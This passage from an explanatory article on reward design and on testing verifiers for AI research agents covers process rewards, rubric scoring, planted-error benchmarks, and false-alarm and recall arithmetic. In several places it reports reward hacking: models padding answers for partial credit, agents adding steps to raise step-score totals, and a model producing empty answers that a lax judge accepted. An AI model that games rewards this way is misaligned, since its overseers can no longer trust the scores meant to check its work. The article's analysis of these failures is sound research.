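| Outcome, execution and method rules | 26.4% | 33.3% | 44.4% | 48% |
| Outcome and trained method scorer | 15.3% | 36.1% | 52.8% | 52% |

The method rules scored 33% and the execution checks 21%, a difference of only three tasks. All four versions were the same model before training, and their scores already differed by more than three tasks then. Neither method reward scored higher than the outcome reward.

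With the trained scorer, the agent reached its best result after 20 updates in all three runs and then got worse. Ma attributes the decline to over-optimising the step scores, with nothing in the training to keep the agent close to its starting point. The reward formula may have contributed, because each step could add as much as 0.2. If a right answer was worth 1, a failed attempt with ten perfect steps would have earned 2.0, more than the 1.8 for a successful attempt with four.

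Ma considers the most robust finding to be that process rewards kept the agent learning on hard tasks. With process rewards, all 60 training steps produced a usable signal, compared with about 37 with outcome rewards alone. But the formula nearly guarantees this result. The signal for each step of an attempt is the reward from that step to the end of the attempt, minus the group's average total reward. Suppose every attempt has five steps and the scorer gives each step the full 0.2. The last step's signal is then 0.2 minus the average total of 1.0, or −0.8. The group counts as usable even though the scorer gave every step the same score.

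Much of the gain from rewarding the method may have nothing to do with judging steps well, even though the result on the expert criteria, 52% against 25% for the outcome reward, looks like the best evidence for it. Ma also trained a fifth version with a general scorer that failed to give a readable score 98% of the time. That version still met 43% of the criteria, though its results varied widely between runs. Rewarding method beyond execution adds at most 7 percentage points, from 45% to 52%, which is within the variation between runs. On 249 general data-analysis tasks, none of the rewards made a noticeable difference.

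The trained scorer did better at choosing among attempts. Picking at random from eight attempts solved 18% of the tasks, the scorer's picks solved 46%, and perfect picks would have solved 67%. Almost all of the gain came on the short and medium tasks, and the long ones improved by only three points. Ma didn't compare the scorer with majority voting, which outperformed several trained scorers in Qiu and colleagues' tests.

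The scorer typically gave wrong steps between 0.7 and 0.8 and sound steps about 0.95. This small difference can be enough to rank attempts. But if the scores are used as a reward, a wrong step receives about four-fifths as much as a sound one, so an agent can increase its total reward more by adding steps than by correcting them.

### Criteria drawn from successful and failed attempts

*AdaPRA* judges the method used in an attempt by criteria drawn from earlier attempts. Its supervisor's verdicts serve only as advice during an attempt, and the paper leaves using them as a training reward to future work. The results still indicate whether the criteria contain useful information.

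To find the criteria, the researchers had a language model compare attempts in the top and bottom quarters for each competition and extract 906 good and bad behaviours. They kept 519 of these and grouped them into 17 criteria, then added two about learning from earlier attempts. One criterion is that the agent should change its approach when repeated experiments stop helping. The supervisor can also add criteria during a task after running a check. In a competition to predict the time until a laboratory earthquake, it added the requirement that predictions can't be negative.

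On 54 hard competitions, the agent's average leaderboard percentile was 25.5 without supervision, 31.8 with the fixed criteria and 36.1 when the supervisor could add more. The criteria came from easier competitions, so the gain from the fixed set shows that they carry over to new kinds of task. That gain could partly come from a stronger model's advice, because the supervisor was never tested without criteria. The further gain from adding criteria is better evidence that their content matters, because both cases used the same supervisor model.

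With DataPRM as the supervisor, the average was 23.1, lower than with no supervision. The score on the easier competitions was also lower, at 54.6 against 60.8. Besides being a much smaller model, DataPRM scores one step at a time, so it can fail to detect when an agent stops at the first model that works.

These criteria would need care as a training reward. They describe what separates high from low leaderboard scores, so they favour accurate prediction and may not favour sound reasoning about causes. A list that changes during training should be harder to exploit than a fixed one, but *AdaPRA*'s supervisor added 177 criteria and never removed any. The supervisor would keep rewarding agents for meeting a criterion after they had learned to meet it without doing better work.

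### Rewarding agents for checking their own work

Peng and colleagues used criteria of this kind as a training reward, though for software engineering rather than science. A language model scored each attempt at fixing a bug on seven aspects, with 85% of the weight on how the agent checked its own work. For example, a high score required tests that reproduced the bug. The instructions told the model to penalise an agent for ignoring a failure but not for encountering one, so ordinary exploration did not lower the score.

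The judge's score rose along with the share of bugs fixed, which went from about 60% to a peak of 70.3%. The two showed no sign of the divergence seen in the video-editing agents. This may be partly because the judge could consult the official tests and the correct fix when grading the agent's tests, and a judge of new scientific work would have no comparable references.

The extra reward may not have been necessary for fixing more bugs. Peng and colleagues also tried running 16 attempts per task and training on eight of them, ideally including three to five successes, so that they could compare successes with failures using outcomes alone. This worked about as well as adding the reward. But the reward was meant to make the agent better at checking its work, and the share of bugs fixed doesn't measure that.

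### Partial credit for a wrong answer

In *Improving Data and Reward Design for Scientific Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on open-ended science questions by scoring its answers against criteria. OpenAI's o3 wrote seven to 20 criteria for each question. When the reward was a weighted average of the criteria met, the trained model learned to collect partial credit by writing longer and longer answers. After 100 training steps, its responses averaged more than 8,000 tokens, compared with about 6,300 for a model that learned from checkable answers.

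Chen and colleagues therefore added a separate, heavily weighted check of the final answer:

$$R=\frac{4a+\sum_i w_i c_i}{4+\sum_i w_i}.$$

Here $a$ is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise, and $c_i$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $i$. The weight $w_i$ is 1 for an essential point, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a common mistake.

These weights allow partial credit to compensate for a wrong answer, although Chen and colleagues write that it can't. One of their sample questions, about the ancestral traits of crocodiles and birds, has 14 criteria with a total weight of 11. A wrong answer that met all of them would score 11/15, or 0.73, while a right answer that met none would score 4/15, or 0.27. Real responses are less extreme, since a wrong answer would usually fail some of the essential criteria too.

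They also describe an optional rule that allows a reward above 0.5 only if the final answer is right. This gives better protection and is preferable to giving every wrong answer zero, which would again leave the agent with nothing to learn from a group of four failures.

The researchers tested the rewards on an open-ended version of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each model started from the same checkpoint and trained on 100,000 checkable questions. The model in the last row also trained on 53,000 open-ended questions.

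| Training reward | Open-ended score | Multiple-choice score |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 16.3 | 47.5 |
| One yes-or-no verdict from a language model | 9.8 | 42.7 |
| Weighted average of the criteria | 18.7 | 48.7 |
| Criteria plus the final-answer check | 23.6 | 50.8 |
| Checkable answers only | 20.8 | 52.4 |
| Checkable answers, and criteria plus the final-answer check | 24.9 | 54.2 |

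The single verdict did worst. In an early run, the judge accepted answers with no content, and the model soon produced mostly empty answers. Correcting the judge's instructions stopped it from accepting them, but its verdicts were still unreliable.

Adding the final-answer check raised the standard deviation of the rewards from 0.10 to 0.24. Chen and colleagues credit this wider spread for the better results. But if their training divided rewards by their standard deviation, as is usual, the wider spread alone wouldn't have strengthened the signal. The check more likely helped by making real differences between answers larger than the judge's errors.

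These results support rewarding more than the final answer, but they don't show that the model learned better methods. Both tests grade answers, and the judge reads only the final response. An agent trained on data analysis with this reward could earn credit for writing "we averaged each patient's readings" even if its code ran the statistical test on all 400 unaveraged rows. The scorer has to check the code to reward the method the agent used.

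## Testing the verifier before relying on it

Before an agent trains on a verifier's scores or an auditor acts on its flags, a test should measure both how many errors the verifier catches and how often it flags sound work. Recall alone is not enough, because a verifier that flags nearly every project, as Static-Audit did, will catch nearly every error.

### Planting known errors

The tester starts with analyses that specialists have checked and found sound, copies each one, and puts a single error into the copy. For the blood-pressure trial, the planted errors might look like this:

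| Type of error | What the tester changes | What counts as catching it |
|---|---|---|
| Silent error | Writes one clinic's patient numbers differently in the two files | Noticing that 34 patients are missing |
| Wrong test | Runs the t-test on all 400 rows | Pointing out that each patient appears four times |
| Ungrounded number | Reports a p-value from a different run | Naming the run it came from, or showing that it isn't this one |
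| Selective reporting | Tests 20 outcomes and reports only sleep | Finding the other 19 tests |
| Unsupported conclusion | Replaces "the trial can't tell" with "the drug has no effect" | Pointing to the width of the interval |

After each change, the tester reruns everything that depends on it. Suppose someone plants a wrong statistical test by typing 0.017 into the report but leaves the old output, 0.2, in the log. The verifier can then catch the error by comparing the two numbers, which doesn't show that it can recognize a wrong test. The last column matters too, because a verifier that flags the small sample when a clinic is missing has not found the error.

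Recall should be reported separately for each type of error. If the planted errors are 80 silent errors and 20 wrong tests, a verifier that catches all of the first and five of the second scores 85% overall but misses three-quarters of the methodological errors. Small samples can also overstate recall. A verifier that catches 20 out of 20 planted errors could have a true recall of only 86%, since a verifier with that recall would get a perfect score about one time in 20. By the same standard, showing that recall is at least 99% takes roughly 300 planted errors without a miss.

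The verifier will also raise objections that aren't on the tester's list, and some of them will be right. GitHub's benchmark for AI code reviewers scores each reviewer twice, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub's ReviewBench puts AI code reviewers to the test* (2026). The first score counts only findings that match a list of validated problems. The second also credits other findings that an AI judge considers valid, so it depends on the judge.

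The answer key may also contain mistakes. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* reports that physicists reviewed 250 model answers that physics benchmarks had marked wrong and found only 12 genuine physics errors. Most of the problems were in the questions, the reference answers and the grading. A person should therefore check each disagreement before counting it against the verifier.

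### What false alarms cost

To measure false alarms, the tester runs the verifier on the original, sound analyses. Sound analyses that look suspicious are the most revealing. *AWS puts AI vulnerability detection to the test* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a security test that Amazon's cloud division built on this principle. Many of its samples come in two versions that differ by a small change. Both may look unsafe, but only one can be exploited. The scientific equivalent is a flawed analysis paired with its corrected version. The agents' journal referees who objected to corrected drafts almost as often as to broken ones would have failed this test. Amazon left out samples that models classified easily, so a tester who copies the design also needs ordinary sound work to estimate the everyday false-alarm rate.

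Even a low rate adds up over a long trace. If a verifier wrongly flags 2% of sound steps, the chance of at least one alarm in a flawless 40-step analysis is

$$1-0.98^{40}\approx 0.55.$$

This assumes the alarms are independent. They probably cluster, because a verifier that misreads a file format may raise an alarm every time the agent opens the file. Clustering would leave more analyses free of alarms but put several in each of the others.

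Now suppose that 2% of all steps are wrong and the verifier catches 90% of them. Of 1,000 steps, 20 are wrong and it flags 18. It also flags 2% of the 980 sound steps, which is about 20. Fewer than half of its flags are real. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of steps that are wrong, $r$ is recall and $f$ is the false-alarm rate, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}.$$

| Sound steps wrongly flagged | Flawless 40-step analyses with at least one alarm | Share of flags that are real |
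|---|---|---|
| 5% | 87% | 27% |
| 2% | 55% | 48% |
| 0.5% | 18% | 79% |
| 0.1% | 4% | 95% |

Raising recall to 100% would increase the share of flags that mark real errors from 48% to only 51%, while halving the false-alarm rate to 1% would increase it to 65%.

When errors are rare, a verifier must wrongly flag very few correct items for its flags to be reliable. *Fake references are not only a medical problem* (Business News This Week, 2026) reports that a team led by Maxim Topaz at Columbia University checked 21.6 million references and flagged 1,135 as fabricated. Two experts reviewed a random 400 of these and confirmed 85.8%. If that share holds for the rest, the tool wrongly flagged about 160 genuine references. That is only around seven in every million references checked, but about one in seven of those flagged, because invented references are so rare.

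Showing that a verifier has a low false-alarm rate requires testing it on many sound steps. If it raises no alarm on 600 independent sound steps, its true false-alarm rate is probably below 0.5%. But 600 steps from 15 traces aren't independent, for the same reason that 400 readings from 100 patients weren't, so the steps should come from many different analyses.

### Repeated runs and papers with several errors

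A language model can give different verdicts on the same trace, so the tester should run it several times. Combining the runs can help, depending on the rule used. Suppose each run catches 70% of errors and wrongly flags 2% of sound steps, the runs err independently, and 2% of steps are wrong. A single run's flags are then correct about 42% of the time. Flagging a step when any of three runs flags it catches about 97% of errors, but only about 25% of the flags are correct. Requiring at least two of the three runs to flag it catches about 78% of errors, and about 93% of the flags are correct.

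| Rule | Errors caught | Sound steps flagged | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 70% | 2% | 42% |
| Flag if any of three runs objects | 97% | 5.9% | 25% |
| Flag if at least two of three object | 78% | 0.12% | 93% |

If the verifier instead catches the same 70% every time, all three rules give a recall of 70%. Repeated runs show which case applies. At least some of the misses by GitHub's code reviewer seem to have been independent. Help Net Security reports that when GitHub merged several runs of the reviewer into one review, recall rose by 13.6% relative to a single reviewer and the cost per review fell by 8%.

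The tester should also plant two or three errors in a single analysis, since real work seldom has exactly one. A verifier that stops after reporting the first serious error will do well on analyses with one error but will miss the others when there are several.

### The CRED benchmark

*Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) reports tests of this kind in economics. Between January and April 2026, their project at the University of Zurich used AI to generate 1,000 papers estimating the effects of policies such as taxes, subsidies and regulations. Hiring skilled reviewers for all of them would have cost too much, so the two economists needed automated verifiers and a way to decide which ones to trust.

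The benchmark is based on a codebook, the Classification of Research Errors and Defects (CRED), which sets out critical types of error that a policy evaluation can contain. Its developers number the versions and expect to revise it, much as doctors revise the International Classification of Diseases. The published results use version 0.92. The benchmark measures a verifier's recall under this scheme, and by September 2026 it had covered 80 configurations on papers with one error each.

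About eighteen months earlier, the first models trained to reason at length caught around 30% of the errors. By February 2026 the best models caught five in six, and in July OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol caught 99%. Over the past year, the lowest price of a verifier with 50% recall fell about 90-fold. Groups of mostly open-weight models working together were very cost-effective.

The 99% result is the strongest evidence against the view that models can rerun code but can't find methodological errors. It is an average over the codebook, so the model could have missed every error of a type that makes up only 1% of the test, but at most a tenth of the errors of a type that makes up 10%.

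Results are similar for clinical trials. GeekWeek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?* describes a study led by Ruslan Rust at the University of Southern California, which repeated a 2008 experiment with language models in place of human reviewers. In the original, 607 reviewers read trial reports containing planted flaws, such as faulty random assignment of patients, and found 27% of the flaws. Of the 15 models tested, Claude Opus 5.5 found 96%, GPT-6.1 Sol found 94%, and the weakest found more than half. The 2008 papers may have been in the models' training data, but the models found just as large a share of flaws, up to 99%, in 58 trials published in 2026.

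The comparison with people is less fair than it looks, because nobody had asked the 2008 reviewers to list every flaw, and many may have stopped once they had a good reason to reject the paper. Nihar Shah, who worked on the hidden-choices study of automated researchers, made this point to *Science* and added that a language model keeps looking for flaws.

The 99% recall should also be reported with a false-alarm rate, because a model can raise its recall by raising more objections. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured precision by having an expert judge the findings, but they used the earlier Codex 5.5, which had the highest recall when they chose it, so their precision result can't be paired with Codex 5.6 Sol's recall.

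Recall also fell when a paper contained more than one error. This matters for agent-written papers, which often have several. The two-error test covered 18 configurations and the repeated-run test covered 10, and neither yet included all the newest models.

The verifiers' confidence scores were poorly calibrated too. A verifier is well calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the findings it gives 90% confidence turn out to be right. An auditor could then send only findings below a chosen confidence cut-off to a person. If only 60% of those findings are right, the cut-off lets through far more mistakes than the auditor intended. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott conclude that the scores can't yet be used to decide when human review is unnecessary. A tester can check calibration without much extra work by grouping a verifier's past findings by stated confidence and counting how many in each group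 were right.

### Locating the first wrong step

CRED tests whole papers, but a step scorer has to locate the error in the reasoning. *LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this on 3,595 written solutions to science and logic problems. Fifteen language models wrote the solutions, and none of the errors were planted. Three annotators read each solution to find the first wrong step or confirm that there was none. The benchmark uses only the first wrong step because later steps that build on a mistake are hard to judge as right or wrong. The researchers dropped a solution if the annotators still had no majority after two rounds of discussion.

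The kinds of first error varied a great deal between the four sciences:

| Field | Wrong background knowledge | Contradicts the given facts | Miscalculation | Faulty logic | Other | All three annotators agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 20% | 12% | 18% | 44% | 6% | 87% |
| Chemistry | 13% | 10% | 47% | 29% | 2% | 82% |
| Biology | 44% | 6% | 5% | 26% | 20% | 76% |
| Computer science | 27% | 21% | 3% | 39% | 10% | 81% |

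Recalculation could therefore catch nearly half of the chemistry errors but very few of the biology ones, where detecting an error mostly requires factual knowledge. Annotators also disagreed most on biology, so some of a verifier's apparent mistakes there may be defensible.

Sun and colleagues tested 22 models, including both PRMs and general language models. Both types were markedly worse at finding errors in these fields than in mathematics, the only subject most of the PRMs had trained on. The PRMs tended to miss more errors, while the general models tended to flag more sound steps as wrong.

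The benchmark's main score can hide that difference. Its F1 is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, one on flawed solutions and one on sound solutions. A verifier that handles 40% of the flawed and 90% of the sound solutions correctly scores

$$\frac{2\times 0.4\times 0.9}{0.4+0.9}\approx 0.55,$$

and so does one with the two figures swapped. The first would be a poor training reward, since most faulty solutions would pass. The second would be exhausting for an auditor. Anyone choosing a verifier should ask for both accuracies.

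A scorer that returns a number also needs a threshold below which a step counts as wrong. Sun and colleagues set one for each field, using 40 solutions that they left out of the test. A laboratory that adopts a PRM would need to set its threshold using its own kind of work. LSR-Ben's science questions come from a general academic test and include no dataset to query, so its results apply more to written reasoning than to steps that run code.

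### Errors that nobody planted

A test with planted errors can include only errors that someone has thought of. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott don't claim that their codebook covers every possible error, and they report results only for detecting errors under a given classification. If a verifier's instructions contain the same list of errors as the test, high recall is partly due to those instructions.

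Vagabond Research's *The Bug That Shipped*, a newsletter about programming, tested five leading models on ten common weaknesses in code by having them write programs and then review their own work, over 3,000 trials. The models found the critical flaw about 13% of the time when given a general request for review. One program retried failed requests at fixed intervals, so thousands of users would retry at the same moment. When asked what would happen if 1,000 clients called at once, the models explained the failure and how to fix it. This is one person's experiment on web services, but it suggests that a model can know about a flaw and still not look for it.

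A tester can measure how much a verifier relies on the error types listed in its instructions by deleting one type, measuring recall on that type, and repeating for each type. If recall drops sharply, the verifier will probably do badly on errors that nobody has listed.

Real errors may also be harder to catch because they have already got past the authors and often the referees. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* collected 91 errors from 83 published papers, each serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. In 2025, no model scored above about 21% on them, though current models should do much better. The early reasoning models had already scored around 30% on CRED, which suggests that real errors are harder, although the two tests cover different fields.

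Some flaws can't be found in the record at all. As an example of what a good verifier should check, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott describe a paper that reports downloading census data, running a two-way fixed-effects regression, and finding that a policy raised some outcome by 15 percentage points with p = 0.02. They note that each claim is either true or false. A log and a rerun could settle whether the analysis used that data and produced that number. But this kind of regression compares changes in places that had the policy with changes in places that didn't. It measures the policy's effect only if both groups would have changed alike without the policy, which nobody can observe. A verifier can find reasons to doubt this assumption, such as different trends in earlier years, but it can't confirm it from the data.

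A tester can measure whether the verifier uses outside information when it has some. Amazon's security test includes samples in which the same kind of code runs in different surroundings, where a network rule may block an attack that looks possible from the code alone. For the blood-pressure trial, the tester could attach different notes to identical copies of an analysis that averages each patient's readings. One note would describe assigning the drug patient by patient, which makes the analysis valid, and another would describe assigning it clinic by clinic, which makes it wrong. If a copy has no note, the verifier should request information about how the researchers assigned the drug. A verifier that gives every copy the same mark isn't using the information in the notes.

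### The 872 "major errors" in astrophysics

In November 2026, a dispute arose over an audit that had skipped most of this testing, or at least had not convinced specialists otherwise. A widely shared post said that Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers, and the results appeared on Casey Handmer's website. The auditors said they had indexed about 150,000 papers, audited 50,000 and checked thousands in greater depth. They also said that most of the errors were in much-cited papers and had not been corrected.

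*In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) objects to both the numbers and the errors. A shallow screen of the 50,000 papers for problems such as plagiarism, retractions and leftover chatbot text found very little. The 872 errors came from a closer look at 659 papers (the 200 most cited and 459 added later), which is about 1.3 "major errors" per paper.

Durrett, a computer scientist, asked the astrophysicist Paul Torrey to look at a few of the audit's claims about papers Torrey knew. The first was about a 2015 paper on how the chemical make-up of galaxies depends on their mass. The claim was that the paper's simulations matched observations only because the paper mixed different ways of calibrating the measurements. Torrey thought "simulations match observations" was perhaps generous but was supported by evidence and wasn't an error, "let alone a moderate one". The audit's proposed correction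 also relied on a calibration that the field generally avoids. Torrey had apparently co-written one of the papers that criticise the 2015 claim, so his defence of it is more persuasive than an ally's would be.

The fourth claimed error, which Durrett's post also discusses, is of a different kind. A method for simulating supernovae allegedly does not conserve momentum exactly, although its paper says it does. A short program could test this by adding up the momentum the method distributes. By contrast, judging whether a result matches observations closely enough requires people who know how uncertain the observations are.

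Durrett concludes that many of the errors are the AI's own and that people are now spending time fixing them. The first claim goes further than the evidence, since Torrey chose a few familiar papers rather than a random sample. Even a good audit would contain many false flags for a specialist to find. For *To Err Is Human* (2025), experts checked 316 possible mistakes that a GPT-5-based tool had flagged in published AI papers, and 83.2% were real. At that precision, about 146 of the 872 flagged astrophysics errors would be false and more than 700 would be genuine. But that tool looked only for objective mistakes, not matters of judgement, so an audit that includes objections to generous wording will probably be less precise.

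On a small scale, AI audits can work very well. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, the mathematician Castillo-Ramirez (2026) describes using AI to check a few dozen published papers. It flagged a mistake in five, and all five mistakes were real. One was in Castillo-Ramirez's own 2023 paper, in a calculation the author had had some doubts about for a while. Five out of five is a small sample, and a mathematician can determine whether such a flag is correct by working through the proof. The bigger difference is that Castillo-Ramirez checked each flag before counting it.

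We don't yet know how many of the 872 errors flagged in the astrophysics audit are real, but specialists could estimate the share in much the same way. If they judged a random 100 and confirmed 80, the true share would probably lie between 71% and 87%. The specialists' own error rate needs measuring too. The research organisation METR asked software maintainers to review code changes without knowing who had written them. They approved only 68% of the human-written changes that their projects had previously accepted, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. The sample should therefore also include some invented errors and some that everyone accepts, all unlabelled.

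### When author and verifier share a model

An agent and its verifier can also agree because both make the same mistake. Suppose an agent runs a t-test on all 400 blood-pressure readings, then checks the test by simulation. It generates thousands of fake trials in which the drug does nothing, runs the test on each, and counts how often p falls below 0.05. But it generates the 400 readings independently, because it also assumed they were independent when it chose the test. The simulated false positive rate is therefore 5%, and the test passes. If the simulation had included four correlated readings per patient, as in the real data, the rate would have been about 29%.

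Tam (2026), in *Verify and Protect Before You Trust*, warns national statistical offices about this risk. If the same tool builds a method and its check, an error in both can cancel out. Tam ranks three degrees of independence:

1. A fresh session of the same model, which hasn't seen the first session's reasoning, can catch slips but shares the model's systematic blind spots.
2. A model from another company or family removes the blind spots specific to one model, though both checks still rely on AI reasoning.
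3. A check anchored outside AI, such as real data with a known answer, a separately built benchmark or a person who took no part in the work, is the most reliable.

Tam requires at least the second before an office adopts a method.

Planted errors are a poor test for shared blind spots, because the agent didn't make them. The tester needs real mistakes by agents from at least two families, which reruns, known answers or specialists have exposed. A verifier from each family then checks all of them. The results might look like this:

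| | Misses among 100 errors by agent A | Misses among 100 errors by agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier from A's family | 30 | 10 |
| Verifier from B's family | 15 | 25 |

In this invented example, verifiers miss 55 of 200 errors made by agents from their own family and 25 of 200 made by agents from the other. Adding up the diagonals allows for one agent making subtler mistakes or one verifier being weaker overall. A reader who looked only at the top row might infer a shared blind spot when agent A's errors are just harder to find.

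The tester can use the same data to judge whether a second verifier is worth having. If two verifiers each miss 10% of errors independently, both will miss the same error only 1% of the time. If the tester finds that both miss the same 7% of errors, adding the second verifier has only reduced the misses from 10% to 7%, and a similar third one would probably help even less. Some overlap is normal because some errors are hard for any verifier to catch, so it is useful to compare a pair from one family with a pair from different families.

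This test still can't count a mistake that every model makes and no specialist has noticed, because nobody would know to include it. Finding such a mistake requires the third kind of check on Tam's list, such as measuring new patients' blood pressure.
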